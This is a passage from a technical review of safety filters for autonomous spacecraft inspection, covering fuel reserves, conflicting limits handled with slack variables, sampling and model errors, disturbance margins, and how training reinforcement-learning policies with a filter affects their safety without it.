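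This protection uses extra fuel. On an approach from 5 km, passive safety raised delta-v from 13.4 to 20.6 m/s. In the close-range tests, active safety raised it from 2.8 to 5.8 m/s when one thruster failed and from 1.0 to 1.8 m/s when seven did. The researchers also simulated 55 total failures with disturbances that their safety calculation ignored, including the effect of the Earth's bulge. Three of the spacecraft drifted briefly into the approach ellipsoid, though they missed the target by kilometres. Enlarging the unsafe regions by a factor of 1.1 kept all 55 out. In *Abort-safe spacecraft rendezvous under stochastic actuation and navigation uncertainty*, Vinod, Weiss and Di Cairano (2022) include such errors in the planning and guarantee safe recovery with high probability.

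All these methods assume that a failed thruster stops firing. Bouvier, Panag and colleagues, in *Resilience of Orbital Inspections to Partial Loss of Control Authority*, study thrusters that fire out of control. A passive safety check does not protect against this. If a thruster on AFRL's 12 kg deputy jammed at its full 1 N, it could push the deputy from rest at 100 m to the 10 m collision distance in 46 s. Bouvier and colleagues show that a spacecraft with enough spare thrusters can still reach any location, but thruster delays prevent it from cancelling the unwanted force immediately.

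### Keeping enough fuel to park

A fuel limit differs from the other rules because the filter burns fuel to enforce them. Written as a barrier function, the 20 m/s budget would give:

```
h  = 20 - delta-v used so far
h' = -( |Fx| + |Fy| + |Fz| ) / m

( |Fx| + |Fy| + |Fz| ) / m  ≤  k × (delta-v remaining)
```

The fuel rule allows less thrust as fuel runs down. With k = 0.1 per second, the deputy could no longer brake at 0.078 m/s² once it had less than 0.78 m/s of delta-v left. The collision rule relies on that braking rate, so the deputy could satisfy both rules and still be unable to stop in time.

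Dunlap and colleagues instead use a latched switching filter. At each step, it simulates the backup controller from the current state and adds the fuel that controller would use to the fuel already used. If the total stays within the budget, the policy keeps control. Otherwise, the backup takes over permanently and steers the deputy onto a closed orbit.

The reserve therefore depends on the deputy's position and velocity. If the deputy is 100 m above the chief and moving forward at the speed limit, it needs at least 0.61 m/s of delta-v to reach a closed orbit, so the filter has to switch before the deputy has used 19.4 m/s. If the deputy is already on a closed orbit, it needs almost no reserve.

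The filter also needs a small margin because it checks the current state, not the state after the next command. Full thrust on all three axes uses 0.25 m/s of delta-v every second, enough to exhaust the budget in 80 s. With one-second steps, the deputy could overshoot its budget by at least 0.25 m/s.

The researchers tested the filter in a 7,000 s simulation of one deputy, with a primary controller designed to waste as much fuel as possible. The filter switched to the backup controller before the deputy reached the fuel limit. The backup steered the deputy onto a closed orbit. Thrust then fell to zero, so the deputy used no more fuel.

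This was a single run, and 7,000 s is 1.14 revolutions, too short to show how long the orbit would last in practice. The reserve covers reaching the orbit but not staying on it. If the deputy entered the 100 by 200 m ellipse with a velocity error of 1 mm/s along the orbit, the ellipse would drift by 18 m per revolution, and its edge would reach the chief after about ten revolutions, or 18 hours.

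The deputy may also break other limits while it is parked, as Dunlap and colleagues acknowledge without listing them. With their values, a deputy that parks from 600 m above the chief travels as far as 1,200 m ahead of and behind it, past the outer boundary of 1,000 m. Its speed along the y axis reaches 1.23 m/s, where the maximum is 1 m/s. Both limits hold if the ellipse extends no more than 487 m above and below the chief.

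The rule about pointing the camera at the Sun can fail on an orbit of any size. In Hill's frame, the Sun and the deputy circle the chief in the same direction and with the same period, so a deputy that parks on the sunlit side stays roughly there. However, the Sun moves at a steady rate, while the direction from the chief to a deputy orbiting in the chief's orbital plane runs up to 19° ahead of or behind a steady rotation. A deputy that parks just outside the forbidden cone can therefore enter it twice per revolution, and it has no fuel left in its budget to move away.

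## Handling limits that conflict

An optimization filter looks for a command that satisfies every limit. Sometimes the thrusters can satisfy each limit on its own, but no command satisfies them all. The quadratic program is then infeasible, meaning it has no solution, so the filter has no safe command to send.

### A corner with no way out

This example adapts one from Breeden and Panagou's *Compositions of Multiple Control Barrier Functions Under Input Constraints* (2022) to AFRL's 12 kg deputy, which has 1 N of thrust per axis. The deputy is flying at 1 m/s into a corner 3 m ahead, where two forbidden zones meet at a right angle. Zone A is on the left and zone B is on the right, and their edges run at 45° to the deputy's path.

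The deputy can avoid zone A by braking at full thrust and also pushing to the right at full thrust, which stops its approach to that edge just in time. It can avoid zone B by braking and pushing to the left. With Fx as forward thrust and Fy as thrust to the left, the barrier constraints are:

```
Zone A:   Fx + Fy ≤ -2 N     satisfied by Fx = -1 N, Fy = -1 N
Zone B:   Fx - Fy ≤ -2 N     satisfied by Fx = -1 N, Fy = +1 N
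Both:     Fx      ≤ -2 N     but the thruster can give only -1 N
```

The two zones require opposite sideways thrusts, which cancel. Only the braking thrust remains, and it would have to be twice the thruster's maximum. At 1 N the deputy needs 6 m to stop, so it will enter at least one zone whatever it does.

### Why separate proofs are not enough

Even if separate proofs show that the deputy can always avoid zone A and can always avoid zone B, it may not be able to avoid both. Each safe set is control invariant, but the command that keeps the deputy in one set can push it out of the other, so the intersection of the two sets may not be control invariant. *SafeSpace* points out that the union always is, because the deputy then has to stay in only one of them.

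According to Breeden and Panagou, designers usually avoid conflicts between limits by assuming that the limits act through separate controls, or that only one limit matters at a time. Neither assumption suits a deputy that must obey many limits at once. In their 2024 inspection study, Dunlap and colleagues enforce 13 limits through six commands, three for thrust and three for torque.

The conflict in the corner comes entirely from the limit on thrust, so stronger thrusters would solve it. In *Compatibility of Multiple Control Barrier Functions for Constrained Nonlinear Systems*, Cohen, Lavretsky and Ames (2025) prove that upper and lower limits on several quantities are always compatible if there is one control for each quantity and the controls can change the quantities independently. Their proof assumes unlimited controls, so it does not rule out this conflict.

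*Feasibility and Explicit Safety Filters for Control Barrier Functions in Linear Systems* (Mousavi, Cohen and colleagues, 2026) includes such bounds. When several limits act along the same direction, each sets a minimum or maximum thrust. A safe command exists if the largest minimum is no greater than the smallest maximum, counting the thruster's own range. For example, if one limit requires at least 0.3 N forward and another allows at most 0.1 N, they conflict, even though the thruster could provide either.

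Engineers can use this test before flight to find every state in which the limits conflict, and to choose the constant k in each barrier constraint so that the limits conflict in fewer states. No choice of k can resolve the conflict when the deputy is in the corner, because its margin there is already zero. The method requires linear limits and linear equations of motion, such as the Clohessy-Wiltshire equations. It would work for speed caps along each axis or flat-sided zones, but not for the spherical zone around the chief.

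### Slack variables

AFRL's filters deal with conflicts mainly through slack variables, written δ, which let the filter relax a limit at a cost:

```
minimize     |u - u_des|²  +  w1 δ1²  +  w2 δ2²  +  ...
subject to   hi' + αi(hi) ≥ δi       for every limit i
             u within the thruster and wheel limits
```

Here u is the command, and each weight w sets the penalty for relaxing one limit. A negative δ lets the deputy approach a limit faster than the filter would normally allow. The deputy breaks the limit only if it then uses up its remaining margin.

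In the corner, equally weighted slack on both zones makes the deputy brake in a straight line and fall equally short of both requirements. With slack on zone B only, the deputy stays out of zone A but enters zone B at 0.7 m/s. By choosing which zone gets slack, the designer decides in advance which zone the deputy will enter.

The weights have to be very large. *Learning Reachability-Based Safety Representations for Real-Time Robot Navigation* (2026) notes that when a limit is active, the filter generally uses a little slack at any finite weight. If a policy requests 1 N more than a speed limit allows, the filter would let through more than half of the excess at a weight of 100, but only about a ten-billionth of a newton at a weight of 10¹².

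Limits with equal weights can still have different priorities because their units differ. AFRL's cap on speed along an axis uses the square of the speed. At 5 m/s, the same shortfall in braking therefore needs ten times as much slack under that cap as under the distance-dependent speed limit, and the penalty is a hundred times as large.

Dunlap and colleagues (2024) recommend a slack weight of zero for limits that the deputy must not break. As printed, this would have the opposite effect, because the filter could break those limits without penalty. In their experiment, they gave the collision limit no slack variable and used a slack weight of 10¹² for all the others. The resulting optimization problem has a solution whenever the deputy can obey the collision limit, even if it can't obey the other limits at the same time.

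McQuinn and colleagues say that at least one limit must have no slack for the solution to be unique. This is not mathematically necessary if every weight is positive, but it makes sense to give no slack to a limit that the filter should never relax.

### Which limits gave way during inspection

Dunlap and colleagues tested ten policies trained with this filter on the same 100 starting conditions. With the filter on, the deputy broke at least one limit in 0.215% of timesteps:

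| Limit | Share of timesteps in violation |
|---|---|
| Speed along x | 0.067% |
| Speed along y | 0.079% |
| Speed along z | 0.061% |
| Temperature | 0.007% |
| Speed limit that depends on distance | 0.001% |
| All others, including collision | 0 |

The researchers attribute these violations to conflicts between limits. They say that both kinds of speed rule would probably have low priority on a real mission, and that designers could adjust the weights if the rules had higher priority.

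The figures for axis speed are odd. The five percentages add up to the total, so the deputy almost never broke two limits at once. But a deputy that obeys the distance-dependent limit can exceed the 5 m/s cap only when it is more than 623 m from the chief, and every run started within 100 m. Policies trained and tested without a filter never broke the cap. Either some filtered runs strayed far from the chief, or the simulation used a cap lower than the printed 5 m/s.

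### Six attitude limits at once

McQuinn and colleagues used one filter to enforce all six attitude rules. In early tests, the spacecraft most often broke the rule about keeping its antenna pointed towards the Earth. Satellites communicate with the ground only during scheduled windows, so the researchers allowed slack in that rule alone.

They then ran 5,000 simulations of 2,000 s each, with exact measurements, no disturbances and no active primary controller. Each run began in a random safe state. The filter succeeded in 98.32% of runs and failed in 84, not counting violations of the antenna rule.

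| Limit broken | Number of the 84 failed runs |
|---|---|
| Sensor too close to the Sun | 43 |
| Wheel speed, y axis | 40 |
| Wheel speed, z axis | 34 |
| Battery charge | 32 |
| Wheel speed, x axis | 4 |
| Temperature | 2 |

In 49 of the failed runs, the spacecraft broke more than one limit. Failures were more common when the y or z wheel started near its top speed. A likely reason is that such a wheel can hardly speed up further, so the spacecraft has little torque left in one direction.

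When the quadratic program had no solution, the simulation sent the unfiltered command to the wheels. In these runs that command was zero, so the spacecraft kept turning. With an active policy, the same design would remove all protection when several limits were at risk.

The researchers also repeated one run with the slack moved from the antenna rule to the Sun rule. They write that the spacecraft then broke the Sun rule and obeyed the antenna rule, but the figure caption lists violations of both rules and of the battery limit. The example therefore does not clearly show that moving the slack protects the other limits.

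### Ranking limits or dropping them

Slack weights are a soft form of priority, because a large enough violation of a low-weight limit can outweigh a small violation of a high-weight one. A strict ranking prevents this by having the filter satisfy the most important limits first and use whatever freedom remains for the rest. *Control Barrier Functions Solved with Hierarchical Quadratic Programming* (2026) applies such a ranking to robots working in contact with people. Strict ranking avoids having to compare degrees Celsius with metres per second, but the filter may accept a severe violation of a low-ranked limit to prevent a trivial violation of a higher-ranked one.

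Some switching designs have a similar drawback. McQuinn and colleagues describe an architecture that has a separate monitor and backup controller for each limit and must prioritise one limit when several are at risk of being violated.

Dropping a limit is simpler than allowing slack, and it makes sense when the limit has no purpose at that moment, as with the antenna rule outside a communication window. At other times, slack gives better protection. In one run by McQuinn and colleagues, the spacecraft broke the antenna rule after about 1,100 s, but the filter enforced the rule at three other times when the spacecraft came close to the limit.

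### Designing limits that work together

Breeden and Panagou prefer to remove conflicts before flight. Their first method is to design each limit as if the thrusters were weaker, which leaves some thrust for the other limits. In the corner example, the designer could assume that the thrusts along the two axes add up to no more than 1 N. The constraints then become:

```
Zone A:   Fx + Fy ≤ -1 N
Zone B:   Fx - Fy ≤ -1 N
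Both:     satisfied by Fx = -1 N, Fy = 0
```

The drawback is that the deputy has to fly more slowly. At 3 m from the corner, it may now approach at only 0.71 m/s, the speed from which it can stop in exactly 3 m. It also has to slow down earlier near either zone even when the other is far away and there is no conflict to prevent.

If the zones meet at an angle sharper than 90°, assuming weaker thrust may not be enough. The second method adds another limit, such as a braking rule for the corner itself, to keep the deputy out of states where the original limits conflict. An algorithm searches for those states, adds a limit to exclude a group of them, and repeats until none remain. Breeden and Panagou applied it to a rotating body with limited torque and an instrument that must not point into either of two cones. The algorithm added two more forbidden cones, after which the filter always had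 a solution. The search can require a lot of computation, and the final safe set is generally smaller than it could be.

Their filter can also adjust how early each limit takes effect by multiplying the strengthening function α by a variable, with a penalty for increasing it. Unlike ordinary slack, this multiplier cannot let the filter violate a limit, because α is zero at the boundary whatever the multiplier's value.

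Recent spacecraft filters do not always include such safeguards. Meinert and colleagues' quadratic program for position enforces an approach corridor, a collision zone and the thrust limits, all without slack. Their safety condition requires the thrusters to be able to enforce the corridor and the collision zone individually, but does not require them to be able to enforce both at once.

### Handing control to a backup

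A filter that finds no safe command can switch to a backup controller, but the switch may come too late. When the deputy was 3 m from the corner, no backup controller could have kept it safe.

An implicit filter avoids this by checking all the limits along one simulated backup manoeuvre. If the manoeuvre passes, at least one series of commands satisfies every limit at once. With a backup that brakes in a straight line, the filter would step in when the deputy was still 6 m from the corner. But it is hard to design one backup that satisfies many limits. Dunlap and colleagues chose an optimization filter partly because they expected switching to be extremely difficult with so many interacting limits on position and orientation.

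Combining several backups helps with orientation as well as with orbits. In a second *SafeSpace* simulation, a satellite with little torque had to keep its heat shield within a safe angle of a fixed direction while following a path around the edge of the permitted region. The satellite could not reach the edge with a single backup controller and safe set, but with five it followed the path and stayed safe. The method still assumes that the safe sets are compatible wherever they overlap.

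### Letting operators set the priorities

The right priorities can change during a mission. Hobbs and colleagues describe a prototype screen from the STARS programme, developed with feedback from US Space Force personnel, that shows each limit as a tile. Operators can drag the tiles or type numbers to rank the limits, change their values, and turn them on or off. Help cards explain how the filter enforces each limit. For the power limit, operators can type a minimum or drag it on a diagram of the battery. A separate timeline shows when the filter intervened and why.

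Hobbs and colleagues had postponed their operator studies, so in 2025 they could not say whether the screen helps people understand what the spacecraft is doing, or trust it only when they should.

Such a screen also makes it easier to create conflicts. Engineers can show that a set of limits is compatible only for the values they check. An operator who raises the minimum battery charge or widens the forbidden angle around the Sun could leave the filter without a solution. The software would therefore need to check new settings before they reach the filter, as the 2022 hazard analysis of the Have Leash aircraft test required.

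## Allowing for wrong models, late checks and faults

The proofs behind the filter hold for an idealised spacecraft. They assume that:

- the filter checks the command continuously
- the equations of motion are exact
- the filter knows the deputy's true position, velocity and orientation
- the thrusters and wheels deliver exactly what the filter commands

No real spacecraft meets these conditions. Engineers can often still keep a guarantee by bounding each error and tightening the safety rules to allow for it, but the tighter rules restrict the policy more.

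### Ten seconds between checks

An onboard filter checks the state at intervals and holds the thrust constant in between. In their 2024 inspection study, Dunlap and colleagues set a speed limit of 0.97 m/s at 100 m from the chief. If the deputy is just under that limit, ten seconds of full thrust along one axis can add 0.83 m/s, nearly doubling its speed. Full thrust along all three axes can add as much as 1.44 m/s. If the filter checks every second, full thrust along one axis can add only 0.08 m/s before the next check.

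Some commands pass the check but later take the deputy over the speed limit. Suppose the deputy is circling the chief exactly at the limit, and the policy requests full thrust at right angles to its velocity. The barrier constraint allows this thrust because at first it only turns the deputy. If the thrust continues, the deputy is only 0.004 m/s over the limit after one second, but it is moving at 1.28 m/s after ten.

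The researchers still ran the policy only every ten seconds, because this shortens the training episodes and gives the policy more relevant data, but they ran the filter every second. Between the policy's decisions, the filter treats its own last output as the new request. A correction can therefore outlast the danger. If the filter changes a request into light braking after two seconds, the deputy may keep braking until the policy acts again.

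The faster filter leaves a small sampling error because its equations include no margin for the one second between checks. Dunlap and colleagues attribute the few remaining violations to conflicts between limits, but late checks could have caused some of them.

### Building the interval into the rule

Breeden, Garg and Panagou (2021), in *Control Barrier Functions in Sampled-Data Systems*, derive conditions that keep a system safe between checks as well as at them. With h positive on the safe side, their least restrictive simple condition is

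```
h'  ≥  -(γ/T) h  +  (T/2) η,      0 < γ ≤ 1
```

T is the time between checks, and η is a bound on how quickly h' can fall before the next check. The first term matches the earlier rule of thumb that k should be at most 1/T, and the second is the extra margin.

The cost depends heavily on T. For the speed limit at 100 m, it is easiest to use h = limit² − speed², for which full thrust on all three axes gives η = 0.042 m²/s⁴. With γ = 1, the margin reduces the speed that the deputy can hold as follows:

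| Time between checks | Margin, T²η/2 | Highest speed the deputy can hold |
|---|---|---|
| 1 s | 0.021 m²/s² | 0.96 m/s |
| 10 s | 2.08 m²/s² | none |

With ten seconds between checks, the margin is larger than the square of the limit, so the condition has no solution even for a deputy at rest. Full thrust on all axes could accelerate that deputy to 1.44 m/s before the next check. Running the filter ten times as often cuts the margin by a factor of 100.

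An older method bounds the error more crudely. Breeden and colleagues prove that their margin is less than half the older method's when both use a single worst-case value for the whole safe set. When they simulated a spacecraft turning to a new orientation, their conditions let it finish in cases where the older method failed.

A discrete control barrier function limits how far h may fall from one check to the next, like the constraint that Wabersich and colleagues use, so it doesn't need rates of change. *Safe Spacecraft Inspection via Deep Reinforcement Learning and Discrete Control Barrier Functions* (van Wijk, Dunlap and colleagues, 2024) uses this approach to filter a learned inspection policy. The approach suits the Clohessy-Wiltshire equations because their exact solution gives the next state for any interval.

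With this approach, the condition is generally not linear in the thrust, so the filter may have to solve a harder problem than a quadratic program. The condition also applies only at the checks, not between them. If checks are ten seconds apart, a deputy moving at 5 m/s travels 50 m from one to the next, so it could be 25 m from the chief at one check and 25 m away on the other side at the next. Both positions satisfy a plain distance rule, but the deputy has flown straight through the chief. The braking version of the rule would catch this case, because a deputy 25 m away and closing at 5 m/s cannot stop in time.

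Commands can also take effect late. *Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems with Input Delays* (2020) extends the sampled approach to delays of known length. An unknown or varying delay would need a further margin.

### Where the linear model goes wrong

The table gives estimates of how far the deputy would be from its predicted position after one revolution if one of the assumptions behind the Clohessy-Wiltshire equations were false.

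| What the model leaves out | Example | Error after one revolution |
|---|---|---|
| Curvature of the orbit | At rest 1 km ahead of the chief | 2.6 m |
| Curvature of the orbit | At rest 10 km ahead | 260 m |
| Eccentricity of 0.001 | Parking orbit starting 100 m above the chief | 6 m |
| Eccentricity of 0.042 | The same parking orbit | 270 m |
| Drag | Constant difference of 0.0000001 m/s² between the spacecraft | 6 m |

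The first error arises because the y axis is straight but the orbit is curved. A deputy 1 km along the axis is 7 cm higher than the chief, so its orbit is slightly larger and slower. This error grows with the square of the distance, so it hardly matters in a task that starts at 100 m.

In an eccentric (elongated) orbit, the chief moves fastest at its lowest point, so the closed-orbit condition y' = −2nx gives the wrong speed and the deputy drifts. An eccentricity of 0.001 changes the chief's altitude by only about 14 km over an orbit. But if the deputy enters a 100 m parking orbit when the chief is at its lowest point, even that eccentricity would make it drift into the chief within a day or two.

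Drag slows both spacecraft, so their relative position is affected by the difference in drag, and this effect grows with the square of time. The 6 m in the table becomes 560 m after ten revolutions and about 4.5 km after two days, so a two-day passive safety check that ignores drag is of limited value in a low orbit. The Earth's bulge also changes the two orbits slightly differently.

For braking and speed rules, which look only seconds ahead, these errors are tiny compared with the thrust available. They matter most for parking orbits and passive safety.

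### A shield for eccentric orbits

In *Safe, Autonomous Multi-Agent Inspection of Space Objects Leveraging Relative Orbit Dynamics*, Stephenson and Schaub (2025) trained and tested policies in a more realistic simulator that includes drag and the Earth's bulge. They sampled orbits with altitudes between 500 and 1,100 km, although they describe their results as covering all low Earth orbits. In the most eccentric orbit sampled, the chief's angular speed around the Earth is about 18% higher at its lowest point than at its highest.

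Their policy chooses a short burn of up to 1 m/s and a time to coast before the next one. A filter, which they call a shield, finds the smallest change to the burn that satisfies two conditions:

1. The deputy stays out of a zone around the chief for the next four revolutions, according to equations for eccentric orbits.
2. After that, it either repeats the same path around the chief or is already clear and drifting away.

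If the deputy is on a safe path before the burn, cancelling the burn keeps it on that path, so the shield always has at least one solution within its own model.

It also chooses which points on the path to check by limiting the time between them to the deputy's distance from the zone divided by its speed. For example, a deputy moving at 0.2 m/s needs its next check within 500 s if it is 100 m from the zone, but within 50 s if it is 10 m away. This keeps the calculation short without letting the deputy pass through the zone between points.

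In 1,000 random cases with a 10 m zone, no shielded inspector collided with the chief. The paper is inconsistent about collisions without the shield, reporting them as both 1% of runs and three runs. The shield changed about 36% of the burns, by 0.052 m/s on average. With it, inspection time rose from 2.18 to 2.42 revolutions and delta-v from 2.63 to 2.93 m/s.

The shield's equations leave out drag and the Earth's bulge, and it has no margin for either, so its guarantee for all future time applies only to the simplified model. The evidence from the realistic simulator is 1,000 runs without a collision, which puts the 95% upper bound on the collision rate at about 0.3%. Enlarging the zone is a simple way to add a margin. In one run, Stephenson and Schaub increased its radius to 100 m, and the policy still finished the inspection, though less efficiently.

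### Planning for an unknown disturbance

An implicit filter relies on simulating the backup controller, so an unexpected push can make the real path differ from the one it checked. Van Wijk, Coogan and colleagues (2024), in *Disturbance-Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions*, surround the simulated path with a tube wide enough to contain every path that the disturbance could cause. They assume only that the disturbance is never larger than a known value, ξ. Two formulas bound the tube's radius after τ seconds:

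```
General case:                     (ξ/L) × (e^(Lτ) - 1)
Backup that shrinks differences:  (ξ/c) × (1 - e^(-cτ))
```

L measures how strongly the system can amplify a small difference between two paths, and c is the rate at which the backup pulls them back together. The filter requires the centre of the tube to stay far enough inside the safe set that the whole tube fits. It also adds a margin for the disturbance acting at that moment.

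The choice of formula greatly affects the tube's radius. With ξ = 0.1 rad/s² and both L and c equal to 0.3 per second, the radius after 1.75 s is 0.23 rad/s with the general formula and 0.14 rad/s with the second. After 10 s, the radii are 6.4 and 0.32 rad/s. With the general formula, simulating further ahead enlarges the set of states that the filter allows up to a point, then shrinks it.

The same method accounts for the time between the points that an implicit filter checks, by adding a margin of roughly half that time multiplied by the top speed. For a distance rule with points one second apart and a top speed of 5 m/s, the margin is 2.5 m. These margins add almost no computation during flight, because the filter can calculate most of them in advance and already has the numbers it needs for the rest.

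The researchers tested the method in a simulation of a spacecraft that must not spin faster than 1 rad/s. With a disturbance of 0.1 rad/s², the spacecraft exceeded the limit several times under an ordinary backup filter and never under the robust filter.

However, the printed values do not meet the proof's condition that the backup can hold the spacecraft in its backup set against any disturbance up to the bound. Cancelling 0.1 rad/s² about either of the two axes with the larger moments of inertia takes 1.2 N m of torque, and the spacecraft has only 1 N m. The filter coped with one particular disturbance in simulation, but this does not show that it would cope with every disturbance of that size.

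The optimization may have no solution even when its conditions hold. Van Wijk and colleagues handle this by switching to the backup, which keeps the spacecraft safe until a solution exists again.

### Estimating the disturbance during flight

A fixed bound has to cover the worst disturbance of the mission. If the filter can estimate the disturbance as it happens, it needs a margin only for the error in the estimate. *Uncertainty Estimators for Robust Backup Control Barrier Functions* (2025) does this for backup-based filters and allows any estimator whose error has a known bound.

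In *Safety Guaranteed Control for Spacecraft Inspection Mission*, Wang, Meng and colleagues (2023) use a similar estimator with a conventional controller for an inspection of the satellite Intelsat-30. Their equations cover eccentric orbits, and they surround the satellite's body, panels and antennas with separate ellipsoids. They assume a bound on how quickly the disturbance changes, but not on its size. A quadratic program finds a safe velocity with an added margin, and a second controller follows that velocity while cancelling the estimated disturbance. The researchers acknowledge that the margin makes the filter more conservative.

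The proof omits one factor, so the margin is guaranteed to be large enough only if one of the controller's gains is at least 1. The proof also puts no limit on thrust, so the real spacecraft might be unable to follow the safe velocity. Backup-based filters avoid this problem.

### Errors in position and speed

The filter acts on an estimate of the deputy's state. *Robust Control Barrier Functions for Sampled-Data Systems* (2023) handles errors in it by tightening the barrier constraint:

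```
h' + α(h)  ≥  disturbance margin  +  K × (largest error in the state)
```

The filter calculates the left side from the estimated state. K measures how much an error in that estimate could change the left side. K grows with the thrust and with the steepness of α, so a filter that acts only at the last moment needs a larger margin.

For AFRL's speed limit, errors in speed matter far more than errors in distance. With the 2023 inspection values, the limit at 100 m is 0.405 m/s. An error of 1 m in distance changes it by only 0.002 m/s, but a possible error of 0.05 m/s in speed lowers the highest safe reading to 0.355 m/s. A filter that allowed for an error as large as DART's, about 0.6 m/s, would correctly have blocked any approach at 100 m, because that error is larger than the limit itself. A filter that assumed a smaller error would have given false assurance, because the guarantee fails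 once the real error exceeds the assumed bound.

In the 2024 inspection study by Dunlap and colleagues, the distance and speed rules have no margin for navigation error. The rule for keeping the sensor away from the Sun has a 10° buffer, which would absorb small errors in orientation.

It is also hard to allow for every kind of error at once. Van Wijk and colleagues point out that an earlier backup-based method allows for bounded measurement errors but assumes exact dynamics. Their own method allows for errors in the dynamics but assumes the filter receives the exact current state.

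A filter can help keep the estimate accurate. Wang and colleagues include a rule that at least one of two star trackers, the cameras that determine orientation, must be free of glare from both the Sun and the Earth.

### Weak thrusters and sudden jumps

If a thruster loses part of its power, the braking formulas overestimate how quickly the spacecraft can slow down. Designing for half the thrust from the start allows for this and need not slow the spacecraft much. With the 2023 values, it lowers the braking limit 1 m outside the collision radius from 0.40 to 0.27 m/s. But the separate speed limit is stricter than the braking limit until the last 68 cm of a direct approach, compared with the last 31 cm at full thrust. With the 2024 values, the test for whether the thrusters can enforce that speed limit already uses 97% of the available acceleration, so the test would fail if they lost more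 than 3%.

Abate and colleagues designed a filter for attitude control that works under nondeterministic assumptions, meaning that unknown quantities may take any value within known ranges. According to Hobbs and colleagues, it keeps sensors out of forbidden zones whatever the primary controller commands. The filter relies on mixed monotonicity, a property of the equations that lets it bound all possible paths by calculating two extreme ones.

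For example, if a thruster on the 12 kg deputy can deliver between 0.9 and 1.1 N, stopping from 1 m/s takes between 5.5 and 6.7 m. Checking the longer distance covers every thrust in that range. With several interacting variables, the two extremes define a box that also contains states the spacecraft could never reach, so the filter may intervene unnecessarily. The STARS team also tested attitude guarantees on hardware at Georgia Tech.

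Some faults change the state abruptly, as when the spacecraft starts to spin faster. Ordinary barrier functions rely on the state changing smoothly, so they cannot prevent a jump across the limit. According to Hobbs and colleagues, the STARS team developed a fault-tolerant filter for such jumps under limits on turning rate. In general, a filter can allow for a jump of known size by keeping the spacecraft that far inside the limit. If the limit is 2° per second and jumps can reach 0.5° per second, the filter must keep the turning rate at or below 1.5° per second. If a larger jump takes the spacecraft past the limit, the barrier constraint can still bring it back, provided the wheels are strong enough.

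Engineers can also train the policy to handle faults. Tammam (2025), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning for Autonomous Satellite Guidance and Control*, varied the simulated conditions during training and added relaxed barrier functions, which discourage violations without strictly ruling them out. In a rendezvous with steadily worsening sensors and actuators, this controller kept its position error within 5 m, while the baseline's error exceeded 45 m and reached as much as 1,000 m. Tammam's controller approached more slowly. The two controllers differed in both training and barrier functions, so we cannot tell from this comparison alone how much the barrier functions contributed. *SAFTER* (2026) also aims to keep learned policies safe when conditions differ from training, by filtering actions according to whether the system can recover.

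Wider margins for all these errors can make a spacecraft slow and waste fuel. *Learning Safety-Guaranteed, Non-Greedy Control Barrier Functions Using Reinforcement Learning* (Wijayatunga, Wallace and colleagues, 2026) addresses this problem for rendezvous. It starts with barrier functions that already account for thruster limits and uses reinforcement learning to make them less conservative while keeping the safety guarantee.

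## Training the policy with or without the filter

A filter can protect the deputy during training as well as in flight. In a simulator, where a crash damages nothing, the main reasons to use a filter are to prevent early crashes from cutting episodes short and to let the policy practise with the filter it will fly with.

A policy always trained with a filter may come to depend on it and never learn to fly safely without it. This matters even if the filter is always used in flight, because filters can fail, as McQuinn and colleagues' attitude filter did when it found no solution.

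### Five ways to connect the filter

At every timestep, the training algorithm stores a record to learn from:

```
SAC:  observation, action, reward, next observation
PPO:  observation, action, reward, predicted value, log-probability of the action
```

With a filter there are two possible actions to store, the request u_des and the thrust actually applied, u_act. Hamilton and colleagues compared five arrangements in their 2022 study:

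| Arrangement | Thrust applied | Action stored | Penalty added to the reward |
|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | u_des | u_des | none |
| No filter, violation penalty | u_des | u_des | when the deputy breaks a limit |
| Filter | u_act | u_des | none |
| Filter, intervention penalty | u_act | u_des | when the filter intervenes |
| Filter, corrected action | u_act | u_act | none |

Suppose the policy outputs a 1 N thrust command towards the chief and the filter reduces it to 0.3 N. With a filter and no penalty, the algorithm stores the 1 N command with the result of the 0.3 N thrust, so the policy learns to control the spacecraft and filter as one system. A 0.3 N command would have produced the same thrust and reward, so training does not favour the safer command. An intervention penalty slightly lowers the reward for the 1 N command. In the corrected-action arrangement, the algorithm stores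 0.3 N instead of 1 N as the policy's command.

The researchers left a sixth arrangement, the neural simplex architecture, for future work. It stores the backup's command with its real result, and the unsafe command the policy requested with a simulated estimate of its result. The algorithm could then learn from unsafe commands without applying them. So far this works only with off-policy algorithms such as SAC.

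### The 880-policy study

*Run Time Assured Reinforcement Learning for Safe Satellite Docking* (Dunlap, Mote, Delsing and Hobbs, 2022) had already compared filters during PPO training. Hamilton and colleagues cite it as a source for their speed limits. They wanted a fairer test of safe training methods in general. When they tried to replicate published comparisons, they found that in some, the safe method had easier starting conditions or was the only one whose settings were tuned. Correcting for this removed almost all the claimed improvement.

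Their own study covered balancing a pendulum, docking in two dimensions and docking in three. For each docking task, they combined the five arrangements with four filters and two algorithms, PPO and SAC. For the pendulum, they used four arrangements, one filter and the same two algorithms. They trained each of the 88 configurations with ten random seeds, which produced 880 policies. They tested every finished policy 100 times with the filter on and 100 times with it off.

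A docking run scores 1 for success and 0.0125 for each metre the deputy moves closer, so a clean docking from 125 m totals about 2.3. Each intervention subtracts 0.001, and each step above the speed limit subtracts at least 0.1, a hundred times as much. Test scores include both penalties, even for policies that trained without them. A score near −20 therefore means the deputy spent well over a hundred steps above the limit.

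### What the dependence results show

A policy is dependent if its score and success rate fall when the filter is off. These are the success rates for PPO with the implicit switching filter:

| Training | 2D, filter on | 2D, filter off | 3D, filter on | 3D, filter off |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No filter | 0.73 | 0.27 | 0.35 | 0.27 |
| No filter, violation penalty | 0.91 | 0.93 | 0.81 | 0.79 |
| Filter | 0.92 | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.44 |
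| Filter, intervention penalty | 0.73 | 0.46 | 0.89 | 0.92 |
| Filter, corrected action | 0.02 | 0.00 | 0.03 | 0.00 |

In two dimensions, policies trained with the filter and no intervention penalty docked in 92% of runs with the filter and only 34% without it. In three dimensions, policies trained with the penalty did about equally well either way (89% and 92%). The researchers conclude that training with a filter always risks dependence, and that chance partly determines whether a particular policy becomes dependent.

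However, policies that had never trained with a filter (the first row of the table) show nearly the same drop in two dimensions, from 73% with the filter on to 27% with it off. The filter turns some crashes into dockings by slowing the deputy down, regardless of how the policy was trained. With the filter off, policies that had trained with it did slightly better than those that had not (34% against 27%), so training with the filter did not make them worse at flying alone. But it did not teach them to slow down, and neither did training without a filter or a penalty.

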